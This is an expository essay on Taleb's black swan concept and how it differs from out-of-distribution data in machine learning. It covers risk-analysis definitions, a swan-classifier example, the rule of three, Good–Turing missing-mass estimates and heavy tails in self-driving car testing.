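# Black Swan Events in Machine Learning and How They Differ from Out-of-Distribution Data

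## Taleb's black swan and the statistical terms needed to apply it

In finance and risk management, a black swan now commonly means an event with very large consequences that people had not allowed for. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, gave the phrase this meaning, mostly through a book he published in 2007. Machine-learning researchers have since used it for several things, from inputs that rarely turn up to dangers whose likelihood people misjudge. They also use the term "out-of-distribution" for data unlike anything a system learned from. An input is out-of-distribution because of how it compares with that data, but whether an event is a black swan depends on what somebody expected and whether the consequences were serious.

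### The bird and the event

Taleb (2007) begins *The Black Swan* with an example about swans. Before Europeans reached Australia, every swan they had recorded was white, and millions of sightings seemed to confirm that all swans were white. One black swan refuted that claim. Philosophers call this the problem of induction. No number of observed cases can prove a claim about all cases, because the next one may be an exception.

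Taleb starts from the logical question of whether there can be an exception. A footnote in the later text of his prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, separates that question from his own, which is how much exceptional events matter in human affairs and how they affect people's ability to predict. He capitalizes "Black Swan" to distinguish the event from the bird, and he sets three conditions for it. First, it lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past pointed convincingly to its possibility. Second, its impact is extreme. Third, after it happens, people come up with explanations that make it look predictable.

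Taleb's examples include the First World War, the spread of the Internet and the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, which he watched from an investment bank in New York. He writes that people would have called him a lunatic if he had raised the possibility of such a crash the day before. The Internet qualifies because a black swan's impact can be good as well as bad. A black swan can also be a highly expected event that does not happen.

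Taleb then shortens the three conditions to a triplet whose first item is "rarity", which is imprecise because rare and unexpected are different properties. A particular lottery ticket almost never wins, yet the people who run the lottery expect some ticket to win and have set aside the prize money. Conversely, something can happen to a great many individuals every year and still completely surprise each of them. A reader who takes "rarity" as the definition will look for low-probability inputs in a dataset, whereas applying "outside regular expectations" requires asking what somebody believed.

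The condition about hindsight, unlike the other two, describes how people behave after the event. Taleb (2004), in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, had already tied it to memory, arguing that people store the past as a compressed story that makes events look less random than they were, and so fail to learn from them. This may well be true, but people explain nearly everything after it happens, so the condition hardly helps to identify black swans. Without it, a black swan is an event with serious consequences that a stated baseline of expectations did not allow for. The baseline is the body of data, set of operating conditions, or beliefs that someone uses to judge what is normal or unexpected.

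### The turkey and the butcher

The baseline matters because two observers of the same event can have different baselines. Taleb illustrates this in the chapter *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker* by adapting Bertrand Russell's story about induction. A farmer feeds a turkey every day for a thousand days. Each feeding strengthens the turkey's belief that people look after it and will keep doing so. On the thousand and first day, just before Thanksgiving, the butcher kills it.

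The turkey collects observations and grows more confident as they accumulate, as textbooks advise. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), an essay on the limits of statistics, retells the story and gives the turkey a statistical department, which reports each day with greater statistical significance that humans care about its welfare. The turkey feels safest on the morning when it is in most danger. In Taleb's view, its experience therefore has negative value, because a turkey with no history would be less sure that it was safe.

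Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. The killing of a turkey is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher, who scheduled it. The footnotes to *On the Plumage of Birds* apply this to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were a black swan for the victims but certainly not for the men who planned them. Taleb there describes the search for an "objective Black Swan", the same for every observer, as the worst misreading of his idea.

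Knowledge can therefore remove a black swan. If the turkey had known about Thanksgiving, its death would have been just as serious but not a surprise. Knowledge, or what people mistake for it, can also create a black swan. Taleb's example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that relied on the methods of two Nobel-winning economists and collapsed in 1998. In his account, the fund's mathematics gave everyone involved confidence they would not otherwise have had.

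The two remaining conditions are also related, because people don't prepare for an event they don't expect, and this can increase the damage. Taleb argues that if officials had taken the possibility of the 2001 hijackings seriously beforehand, airlines would have locked their cockpit doors and the attacks would not have taken place. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami is a clearer example, because expecting the wave could not have stopped it, but a warning system and emptier coasts would have reduced the deaths.

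### Grey swans, and how much one observation can weigh

Many disasters are partly predictable. People know that earthquakes happen, and roughly where, but cannot give the date or size of the next one. The *Glossary* of Taleb's book calls such an event a "Mandelbrotian Gray Swan", after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. It defines this as a Black Swan that we can partly take into account, though we cannot fully work out its properties or calculate precise odds. Its examples include stock market crashes and blockbuster books. In a passage quoted in *Swans Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, an article from GARP, an association of risk managers, Taleb makes a sharper distinction, calling grey swans "modelable extreme events" and black swans "unknown unknowns".

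Under the first definition, a grey swan is a kind of black swan, while under the second, nothing can be both. The second is easier to work with, provided that one specifies whose expectations are being considered. Taleb counts the crash of 1987 as a Black Swan but lists crashes in general as grey because traders' expectations changed. Traders in October 1987 had not allowed for such a fall, but afterwards, by his account, half the traders in America braced for another every October.

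The journalist Udland (2014), in *Nassim Taleb*, made a related complaint about the bank Société Générale, which published a quarterly chart of "Black Swan" risks. Udland argued that an event can't be a black swan once someone has acknowledged that it is possible. That seems right for the analysts who drew the chart and for any client who acted on it, but it doesn't follow for everyone else, since an event on one firm's list can still ruin another firm that never read it. The later dispute over whether the COVID-19 pandemic was a black swan is about much the same point.

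Taleb thinks that how well the past can prepare anyone for extremes depends on the kind of quantity involved. In *The Speculator and the Prostitute*, the book's third chapter, he imagines a stadium holding a thousand people chosen at random. Adding the heaviest person imaginable, at three times the average weight, barely changes the total weight. Taleb puts this person's share at about half a per cent, but three parts in 1,003 is nearer 0.3 per cent, which strengthens his point. If the quantity is wealth and the person added is Bill Gates, with a fortune of about 80 billion dollars, he owns about 99.9 per cent of the total.

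Taleb uses the name Mediocristan for domains where no single observation matters much to the total once the sample is large, as with height, weight and calorie consumption. In Extremistan, one observation can outweigh all the others together, as happens with wealth, book sales, deaths in war and earthquake damage. In statistical terms, these quantities have heavy-tailed distributions, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate totals and averages. Taleb gives an example from his own trade, a portfolio of derivatives that depended on British interest rates. Close to 99 per cent of its variation between 1988 and 2008 came from the single day when the European Monetary System broke down.

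How much we can learn from a sample depends on whether the quantity is thin-tailed or heavy-tailed. Measurements of a hundred people give a decent estimate of average height. For a heavy-tailed quantity, the observation that will determine the average may not have occurred yet, and waiting for it takes a long time. Taleb roughly estimates that measuring the frequency of an event that happens once in 1,000 days takes perhaps 3,000 days of records, and that an event that happens once in 5,000 days takes 15,000 or more. All of this assumes that the past represents the future, which he grants only for the sake of argument.

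The procedure is also circular, as the *Glossary* explains. To know how much data is enough, one must know what kind of distribution the data come from, because a heavy-tailed distribution takes much more data to identify than a well-behaved one. But the only way to find out the kind of distribution is to look at the data. As a precaution, Taleb treats a domain as Extremistan whenever he does not understand its structure, without claiming that every such domain really is Extremistan.

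An event in Extremistan is not necessarily a black swan. Heavy tails make it possible for a single event to be ruinous, but whether that event is a surprise depends on what the observer expected. If an insurer holds reserves against an enormous earthquake and one occurs, the earthquake is not a black swan for that insurer, because it foresaw that kind of loss.

### A swan classifier

Applying these ideas to machine learning requires knowing what a learned system takes from its data. Suppose an airport beside a lake in northern Europe wants to hold take-offs whenever a swan is near the runway, because swans are heavy enough to wreck a jet engine. Writing rules to recognise a swan in a photograph would probably be too hard, so a programmer trains an image classifier instead.

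The *input* is one photograph from the runway camera, stored as 120,000 numbers (three colour values for each of 200 by 200 points). The *training set* is a collection of, say, 10,000 past photographs that a person has labelled "swan" or "no swan". The model is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns the 120,000 values into a score between 0 and 1 for "swan". During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

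If every swan in the training set is white, whiteness is an easy way to tell the two labels apart. The parameters will very likely come to depend on it, even though the finished program contains no explicit rule that swans are white.

Engineers assume that the 10,000 photographs are a sample from a *training distribution*, a probability distribution over all possible labeled photographs. Under this distribution, a white swan at dawn is fairly likely, a swan in a snowstorm is unlikely, and a hospital X-ray is almost impossible. Nobody has ever seen this distribution or written it down. Taleb argues that statisticians in general observe events but never the distribution, and that many distributions fit the same events while assigning different probabilities to events that haven't been observed.

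Engineers then assume that future photographs will come, independently of one another, from the same distribution, which lets them estimate future error from a test. If they test the classifier on 1,000 labelled photographs not used in training and it gets 30 wrong, the observed error rate is 3 per cent. The standard error is about half a percentage point (the square root of 0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000), so the true rate very probably lies between 2 and 4 per cent. If next year's photographs come from a different distribution, the calculation is still correct for the original one but does not apply to them.

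The same kind of calculation can be applied to the turkey. If p is the chance of slaughter on any given day, the probability of 1,000 days without slaughter is (1 − p) to the power 1,000, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 0.003. After 1,000 days, the turkey could therefore have concluded with 95 per cent confidence that its daily risk was below about 0.3 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that day 1,001 was another draw from the same distribution is false, because the farmer had been working towards a date all along.

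The 3 per cent error rate also doesn't reflect how serious each error is, so a needless delay and a swan in the engine each count as one mistake. Taleb distinguishes decisions that depend only on whether a statement is true from those that depend on how much is at stake if it isn't. Letting an aircraft take off is a decision of the second kind, but the test score measures only what matters for the first.

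The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives a probability (or, for continuous quantities, a density) above zero. A white swan asleep in fog with its head under its wing may appear in none of the 10,000 photographs, but it is still inside the training distribution's support because such scenes do occur on that lake, though rarely. If no black swan had ever lived within reach of the camera, a photograph of one would be outside the support.

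The engineers often could not tell from the photographs alone whether a photograph of a black swan was impossible or just uncommon. If one photograph in 50,000 showed a black swan, a training set of 10,000 would still contain none about 82% of the time. Finding none is therefore roughly what they should expect in either case.

Informally, an *out-of-distribution* input is one that does not come from the training distribution. The X-ray is an obvious case. So is the black swan, assuming there were none near the lake, even though it resembles the training photographs in almost everything except colour. Researchers have proposed several formal criteria, which sometimes classify borderline inputs differently. For any input with the right number of pixels, the classifier can only return a score between "no swan" and "swan", so it will give the X-ray a score too, possibly 0.98.

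Suppose a black swan escapes from a zoo and settles beside the runway. The classifier, which depends on whiteness, gives it a score of 0.02, and the control tower clears the next departure. The bird might stay on the grass, leaving only a wrong entry in a log, or it might fly into an engine and bring down the aircraft. The photograph is the same in both cases, and so equally out-of-distribution, but only the crash has the consequences that Taleb's term requires. Even the crash is a black swan only relative to somebody's expectations. It might not be one for the zookeeper, who knew the bird was loose and had seen which way it flew, much as the turkey's slaughter is not one for the butcher.

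The classifier has no expectations to consult. Its parameters turn a photograph into a score for "swan", but they don't provide an estimate of how likely such a photograph was to arrive or a list of what the engineers had ruled out. Other kinds of model do assign a probability to the input itself, but a low probability is still a comparison with the training data and doesn't indicate how much harm a wrong answer would do. Nobody can inspect the training distribution directly. Several people believed different things about the lake, and most of them never wrote those beliefs down. If the aircraft crashes, it is therefore unclear whose surprise determines whether the crash was a black swan.

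## What machine-learning and risk researchers call a black swan

Risk analysts have had to decide whose surprise matters, because other people rely on their assessments. Terje Aven, a professor at the University of Stavanger in Norway, leaves that choice to whoever uses the term. In his 2013 definition, which Amyotte, Margeson and colleagues quote in *There is no such thing as a black swan process incident*, a black swan is an extreme event that is a surprise relative to the present knowledge or beliefs of "persons to be specified". Aven keeps two of Taleb's conditions, surprise and extreme impact, and leaves out the one about hindsight. The word "present" ties the definition to a date, so an accident that would surprise an engineer in March may not surprise her in April if she has since read a relevant report.

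### What the assessor did not know

*Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) divides black swans into three types by what people knew beforehand. *Unknown unknowns* are events that nobody knew about. *Unknown knowns* are events that some people knew about, but not those assessing the risk. The third type consists of events that the assessors had considered but did not believe would happen because they seemed so improbable.

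In the airport example, the escaped swan was an unknown known for the engineers, because the zookeeper knew about it. If the airport's risk assessor had thought of escaped zoo birds and ruled them out as too unlikely, the same crash would have been a dismissed event. An unknown unknown would have to be something no one had ever come across, perhaps a new disease that made swans fly towards the noise of engines.

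Aven separates the types because they require different measures. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2020) point out in *Dragons, black swans and decisions* that many unknown knowns would disappear if people asked around or did some research. The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England looks like an unknown known. According to Amyotte and colleagues, a belief that cold petrol vapour could not explode in the open air played a key role, yet similar explosions had already happened in New Jersey in 1983, France in 1991 and Italy in 1995.

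More research helps less with dismissed events because assessors already know about them. Ale and colleagues attribute the dismissal to a habit of treating improbable events as impossible. They put the chance that a flight fails to arrive at 1 in 5 million, which a passenger can reasonably ignore. But airlines operate about 37 million flights a year, so at that rate about seven would crash annually (Ale and colleagues say nine). More than 500 people died in such accidents in 2018.

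Assessors still have to dismiss some events, however. Ale and colleagues recall that analysts of nuclear power stations once included a mushroom-cloud explosion, which is physically impossible in such a plant, in case the scientists were wrong. They gave it a probability of one in a billion. As engineers made the plants safer, the other risks shrank until the impossible one dominated the results. Kaplan and Garrick responded in 1981 by redefining risk to include only events with a plausible scenario. Their definition excludes impossible events, but it also excludes any real danger for which nobody can yet describe a scenario.

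Ale and colleagues also think the term has become too broad. They say Taleb coined it for a complete surprise to everybody, and they regard only unknown unknowns as real black swans. This misdescribes Taleb, who rejected the idea that a black swan is the same for every observer. Their account is also hard to reconcile with their own remark that the black swans a Dutch expedition found in 1697 did not surprise the people who already lived in Australia. For those people, the unexpected event was the arrival of tall white humans.

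Their complaint is stronger when it concerns what people should do about black swans. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven was a key contributor, applies the term to serious events that the industry had not thought of, had ignored or had considered unrealistic. Its preface urges companies to detect black swans in time. A company can do this when somebody understands the danger and the company has overlooked or dismissed it. If nobody knows that the danger exists, the company can only watch for early signs of something odd.

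### Perfect storms

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a professor of management science and engineering at Stanford, uses the term much more sparingly. In *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (2012), she complains that industry and government have used both phrases as excuses for waiting until an accident happens. She connects them with two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from chance, as with a roll of dice, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing enough.

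The uncertainty in a perfect storm is mainly aleatory, because rare but familiar events happen to coincide, whereas in a black swan it is epistemic. According to a Society for Risk Analysis summary of Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's paper, published in Claims Journal (2012), epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in people's understanding of a phenomenon. In the extreme case, they do not know that the phenomenon exists. Stanford's account of the research, *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), reports her view that true black swans are extremely rare and gives the AIDS virus as one of very few examples.

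Analysts can estimate the probability of a perfect storm if they notice when one failure makes another more likely. Suppose that a power station loses its outside electricity supply on one day in 1,000, and that its backup generators are out of action on one day in 1,000. If these failures are independent, they coincide on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. But if half the power cuts come from floods that also disable the generators, they coincide on at least one day in 2,000, or more than once every six years. The analyst can make the second calculation with existing science, but has to realise that a flood can cause both failures.

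The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident is Paté-Cornell's main case against the excuse. Claims Journal reports that the plant's designers allowed for a 5.7-metre wave, the size of the one that reached the area after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. The 2011 tsunami was 14 metres high. Historical records showed that at least two large tsunamis had struck the area before. One in 869 went 4 kilometres inland, and another in 1611 had an estimated maximum height of about 20 metres.

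Paté-Cornell therefore considers Fukushima a failure to use available knowledge rather than a black swan. Under Aven's definition, the accident could still have been a black swan for the designers if they did not know about the earlier waves or thought a repetition too improbable. The two researchers can agree on every fact about the accident and still classify it differently, because Paté-Cornell asks whether anyone could have known and Aven asks whether certain people expected it.

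Paté-Cornell's distinction between kinds of uncertainty is useful even without the labels, because a single probability can hide the difference. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association compares a 50 per cent chance of heads with a 50 per cent chance of a terrorist attack. People know a great deal about coins, but the figure for the attack may be little more than a guess. Paté-Cornell notes that the standard axioms of rational choice merge both kinds of uncertainty into one probability. A decision-maker may still be averse to ambiguity and prefer well-understood odds to guessed ones.

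Industrial safety specialists have disagreed about other accidents too. Amyotte and colleagues found that Murphy and Conner classified the 2010 Macondo oil well accident as a black swan in 2012 but said in 2013 that it was not one. Amyotte and colleagues attribute such differences to what the observers know, and conclude that a "knowledge society" should have no black swans.

Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion. They show that warning signs preceded serious accidents, but a warning sign rules out surprise only for people who have seen and understood it. Under Aven's definition, an accident can be a black swan for the staff of one refinery even if the staff of another could have explained it to them.

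Hindsight makes these disputes harder to settle. Thekdi and Aven (2023), in *Risk science applied to major risk events in history*, observe that many events labeled black swans could, in hindsight, have been foreseeable. This is probably true, but after a disaster it is easy to pick the one relevant record out of thousands, as Taleb warns in his third condition. The records of the 1611 tsunami existed long before the reactor did, so Paté-Cornell's argument doesn't depend entirely on hindsight. It would be stronger with a count of the other plants that had equally alarming records and came to no harm.

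### Stop signs and tail events

Early work on machine-learning safety used the term more loosely. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out a research agenda that begins with robustness, the ability of a system to withstand unusual or hostile conditions. Under robustness, it discusses black swans together with "tail risks" without defining either. It calls for systems that can endure once-in-a-century events and mentions the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and a sudden stock market crash in 2010.

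Their most detailed example is the more ordinary task of recognising stop signs. A self-driving car must recognise signs that are tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel. It must also ignore stop signs on a shirt, the side of a bus, an open gate or a raised toll-booth arm, and one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that even models trained on petabytes of driving data were not robust to rare road scenes, and that an error about a stop sign can directly cause a fatal crash.

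These situations are rare, but they aren't hard to think of once someone has listed them. A company that reads the list can photograph its staff in stop-sign shirts, label the pictures "ignore" and add them to the training set. It may not know how often such shirts appear beside roads, but it knows what it is preparing for. If a company had never thought of the shirts, and its car braked for one on a motorway and caused a pile-up, the pile-up could still be a black swan for that company in Aven's sense. The shirt would only be the input that led to it.

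Hendrycks and colleagues seem to mean more than unusual events that can be named in advance. They refer to long-tail events "outside prior experience", and they list black swans, long tails and "structurally novel events" separately, which suggests that they did not regard them as quite the same. They propose simulated data and harsher tests for unusual situations, but also models that adapt after deployment, since nobody can anticipate everything during training.

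Hendrycks's later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, separates the ideas that the agenda had combined. A *tail event* is rare and has a large impact. A *black swan* is a tail event that was also "largely unpredictable to most people before it happened". A very large earthquake in California would be a tail event but not a black swan, because people there know that one will probably come.

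A single tail event can dominate an average whether or not anyone expected it, as Bill Gates's wealth does in Taleb's stadium example. In the textbook's example, one event with an impact of 10,000 raises the mean from 4 to 14 but leaves the median at about 3.

Hendrycks considers a stricter definition, under which a black swan must be an unknown unknown for everybody, but chooses the looser one because it is more practical. COVID-19 therefore qualifies, because most people were not thinking about a pandemic, even though epidemiologists had warned several governments for years that they were poorly prepared for one. However, in the online summary of the chapter, he calls black swans "essentially unpredictable unknowns", which would exclude an event that specialists had predicted.

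"Most people" works badly as a baseline for specialised technology, though it is reasonable for a pandemic, which affects nearly everyone. In 2012 a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment in the following weeks. Amyotte and colleagues say this accident was not a black swan by any definition, because sulfidation corrosion is a common problem in refineries and earlier inspections had given warning. But most people have never heard of sulfidation corrosion, so if Hendrycks's working definition is taken literally, a failure familiar to refinery engineers might count as a black swan.

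### Harm to a whole society

Legal scholars writing about AI have moved the term further from model inputs. Noam Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) applies it to large-scale harm to society from the widespread adoption of unsafe AI. Kolt includes all three of Taleb's conditions, describing black swans as highly consequential, difficult to predict and easy to explain afterwards. His possible examples include crop failures caused by systems that manage farms, and chatbots that subtly shift the values of millions of people.

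Kolt argues that such risks come from interactions between a technology and the organisations, rules and incentives around it, rather than from a single piece of technology. A chatbot could give slightly slanted answers to ordinary questions. The harm would come from the combined effect of all the answers, so an engineer who searched for unusual inputs would not find it.

His account has the same problem as the stop-sign list, because he describes the dangers he says are hard to predict. Researchers already knew about one of them, the use of drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons. This matters less for his purpose, which is to persuade regulators to prepare. The first of his five principles for regulation is "anticipation", and he complains that current proposals neglect large-scale harm. His black swans are best understood as events that some scholars have anticipated but existing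 regulation has not allowed for.

### Rare and unforeseen

The table compares these uses. "Unseen" means that nothing like the event has happened before, and "unforeseen" means that the relevant people did not expect it.

| Author | What the black swan is | Must it be unseen? | Must it be unforeseen? | Must it be harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taleb | An event | No, but nothing earlier pointed to it convincingly | Yes, by the observer in question | No, but its impact must be extreme |
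| Aven | An event | No | Yes, by specified people, who may have dismissed it | Its impact must be extreme |
| Paté-Cornell | An event or phenomenon | Yes, in the strict sense | Yes, by everyone | Its consequences must be serious |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Unusual inputs and events, without a definition | No | Not in the stop-sign examples | Not stated, but errors may be fatal |
| Hendrycks | A tail event | No | Yes, by most people | No, but its impact must be large |
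| Kolt | An outcome for society | No | It must be hard to predict | Yes |

Most of these definitions require surprise, though they differ on who must be surprised. The exception is the 2021 agenda, whose stop-sign examples are only rare. Both rare and unforeseen inputs cause trouble for a trained model, but the difference between them matters when someone tries to calculate a risk.

Hendrycks gives the usual formula, in which the risk of a system is a sum over hazards:

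Risk = Σ P(hazard) × severity(hazard)

Here P is the probability of each hazard, and Σ means the analyst adds up the products. A rare but foreseen hazard has its own term in this sum. The analyst may misjudge its probability, and small errors can matter a great deal. In the textbook's example, a gamble has a 99.9 per cent chance of winning 15 dollars and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 10,000. On average it gains about 5 dollars, but if the chance of losing is really 0.3 per cent, it loses about 15. Better data about that chance would fix the problem.

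An unforeseen hazard has no term in the sum, so even if an analyst measured every listed probability perfectly, the sum would omit it with no sign that anything was missing. A dismissed hazard is on the list, but the analyst has in effect set its probability to zero. Lee and colleagues base their formal definition of a black swan on misjudgements of this general sort.

Unforeseen things needn't be rare, either. Suppose the airport replaces its runway camera with an infrared one and nobody tells the engineers. Every photograph from that day on is of a kind the classifier has never processed. Engineers who had prepared only for occasional oddities would not be ready for a permanent change in the input.

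These comparisons are a reason to keep the earlier working definition of a black swan: an event with serious consequences that a stated baseline of expectations did not allow for. This definition covers all of Aven's types, including events that assessors dismissed, because assessors who thought something would never happen and took no precautions did not allow for it. It is broader than Paté-Cornell's definition, and anyone who uses the term must say whose expectations they mean and when those people held them.

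The definition applies only to events, so inputs need their own terms. A *rare expected input* has a low probability, but either someone foresaw its kind or existing data allow an estimate of how often such inputs occur overall. A *novel input* is of a kind absent from the stated baseline. The stop sign on a shirt is a rare expected input for a developer who has read the 2021 list. It is a novel input for a developer whose data and plans never included such a thing, but a car that correctly ignores it has not caused a black swan.

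## Rare inputs that can be expected before they are seen

A developer who has never photographed a stop sign on a shirt can still estimate an upper limit on how often one will appear, using only the number of scenes observed without one. The turkey's figure of 0.3 per cent came from the same calculation, so the estimate is useful only if the future resembles the past.

### When nothing has happened yet

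Suppose an event has probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is very close to e^(−np), which is almost exactly 0.05 when p = 3/n. If p were larger than 3/n, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5 per cent. After n independent trials without an event, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

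Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 3 per cent, so they do not prove that the operation is safe.

At the airport, none of the 10,000 training photographs shows a black swan, so the probability that a new photograph shows one is very likely below 3 in 10,000. If the camera takes 500 photographs a day, a black swan could still appear as often as about once a week. The bound assumes that the photographs are independent. Photographs of the same few birds taken every ten seconds provide much less information than photographs from 10,000 separate visits to the lake, so the true bound is higher.

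The rule of three requires very large samples for very rare events. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop. To show that its cars have a critical mishap less than once in 100 million miles, a company must drive them 300 million miles without one. Koopman advises testing for three to ten times the target interval and settles on a billion miles, about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

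### Counting the kinds seen once

The rule of three works for an event that somebody has named in advance, but not for "anything new", because every kind of scene in the company's data was new when a car first encountered it. The *Good–Turing estimate* uses these first appearances to predict how many more there will be.

According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Operators chose a three-letter sequence from a book that listed all such sequences in random order, and they tended to open the book at the same places, for instance where the binding was creased. Turing had a sample of past choices and wanted to know how likely the current one was to be among them. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

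Suppose a company has recorded 50,000 driving scenes and sorted them into kinds, and it finds that 400 kinds appear exactly once. To estimate the chance that the next scene will be of a kind it has never recorded, the company can take one scene out of the collection at random and pretend that this one arrived last.

The scene the company took out would have looked new only if its kind appears nowhere else in the collection. The chance of picking such a scene is 400 in 50,000, or 0.8 per cent. Since the scenes are independent draws from one distribution, their order doesn't matter, and the next scene should be about as likely to look new as the one taken out. So about 0.8 per cent of future scenes, or one in 125, will be of an unseen kind. This total probability of all unseen kinds is called the *missing mass*.

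The algebra gives the same result. A kind with probability p stays out of a sample of n scenes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and it appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding over all kinds gives two averages:

Expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

Expected number of kinds seen once, divided by n = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term in the two sums differs by a factor of (1 − p). This factor is nearly 1 for rare kinds, and common kinds add almost nothing to either sum because they nearly always appear many times. McAllester and Schapire prove that the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/n, which here is 0.002 of a percentage point.

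An unlucky sample can make the estimate wrong. McAllester and Schapire also give an upper bound that holds for every possible distribution. In this example, the bound is about 4.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, six times the estimate. The typical error is probably far smaller, since the bound has to hold even for distributions where the estimate is unusually inaccurate, but a company that needs a guarantee should quote the bound.

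The estimate is weakest when the missing mass is tiny. If every kind in the collection appears at least twice, the estimate is zero, even though an unseen kind may turn up once in 100,000 scenes. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no method can estimate the missing mass with a small relative error without some assumption about the distribution. An error of a thousandth of a percentage point is small in absolute terms but could be a hundred times the missing mass itself.

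Software testers use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop. In *fuzzing*, a program feeds automatically generated inputs to another program to find errors. *STADS* (2018) treats the different behaviours that these inputs cause as species, and the test as a search for new ones. The expected number of further inputs until the next discovery is one divided by the estimate, which would be 125 at the rate in the driving example. If a run finds no errors, the estimate also gives an upper limit on the probability that one remains undiscovered, but only for errors that the fuzzer's inputs can reach.

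### What the total leaves out

The company now knows that one scene in 125 will be of an unseen kind, but it doesn't know whether those scenes will contain mattresses on the motorway, unusual paint on lorries or something else. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the many existing results about missing mass concern only the total probability of unseen events and do not apply to individual ones.

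The rule of three gives a rough idea of how many unseen kinds there must be. Any particular kind that is absent from 50,000 scenes probably has a probability below 3 in 50,000, or 0.006 per cent. It would take more than 130 kinds with that probability to make up 0.8 per cent. A few of the unseen kinds may be more common than this limit, because the rule applies to a single kind chosen beforehand, and with many kinds there are many chances for an exception. Still, the company should expect a hundred or more separate gaps in its data.

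These gaps barely affect a test score. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits a model's accuracy into accuracy on well-represented kinds of input and accuracy on the rest, each weighted by how often those inputs occur. Suppose the driving model is right on 99.5 per cent of scenes of familiar kinds but only half of the scenes of unseen kinds, which make up less than 1 per cent of all scenes. Its overall accuracy is still 99.1 per cent, but the unseen kinds produce about 45 per cent of its errors.

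Pal and colleagues count a kind of input as poorly supported if it appears fewer than some chosen number of times, since a model seldom learns much from one or two examples. In a set of 275 hospital admissions, they estimated that diagnoses recorded fewer than five times held about 95 per cent of the probability. They computed this from the observed frequencies rather than with a Good–Turing estimate, so every unseen diagnosis has a probability of zero. The figure therefore shows how thinly the 275 admissions are spread over many diagnoses, but not how probable the unseen diagnoses are.

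The estimate also doesn't measure harm. Pal and colleagues propose multiplying each kind's probability by a weight for its consequences, which is sensible when engineers can list the kinds, for example every combination of activity and sensor position. But they can't assign a weight to a kind they haven't listed. The expected harm from unseen scenes is 0.8 per cent times their average harm, which the company can't measure because it has never observed any of them.

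### Averages that settle slowly

Even for accidents that have happened before, the average harm may be hard to estimate if their costs are heavy-tailed. An insurer's average claim may rise only slightly for years and then double because of a single new claim, even after 1,000 earlier ones.

Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, estimates how much data heavy-tailed distributions require for a stable average. His benchmark is the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution, the thin-tailed bell curve that roughly describes height. He estimates that an equally stable average takes 120 observations from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a symmetrical curve with heavier tails. It takes 543 from a Pareto distribution, which has one long tail, even if its extremes thin out at the same rate. For the Pareto distribution behind the "80/20" rule, in which a fifth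 of the people own four-fifths of the wealth, he estimates more than a billion.

These figures come from an approximate formula, and they look too high. Taleb measures stability by the average absolute error of the mean. A standard inequality shows that, by that measure, about 75 observations are enough for the Student t and about 115 for the milder Pareto, while the 80/20 distribution needs a number in the low millions. His ranking does not change, and neither does the practical lesson that no robotaxi company could wait for a million serious accidents of its own before estimating their average cost.

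Some evidence suggests that driving behaviour has heavy tails too. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that simulators calibrated on real driving often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they represent rare behaviour badly. The researchers fitted a heavy-tailed curve with only one or two parameters to the behaviour of both human drivers and automated vehicles. A simulator that uses a thin-tailed curve instead can match ordinary traffic closely and still produce too few crashes.

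### Fixing surprises one at a time

Engineers also speak of a heavy tail when a large share of the surprises on the road are of kinds that are each extremely rare. Koopman argues that the obvious approach of driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on may stop being worthwhile long before the car is safe. He uses two imaginary worlds in his slides to make the case.

Suppose an untested car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average, and the company then drives a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the company will meet each kind about ten times and, with luck, can fix them all.

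Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. The company again meets about 1,000 surprises during the test, but nearly all are different. If it fixes every one perfectly, it removes 1 per cent of the kinds, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The company would have to drive about 69 billion miles to double that distance.

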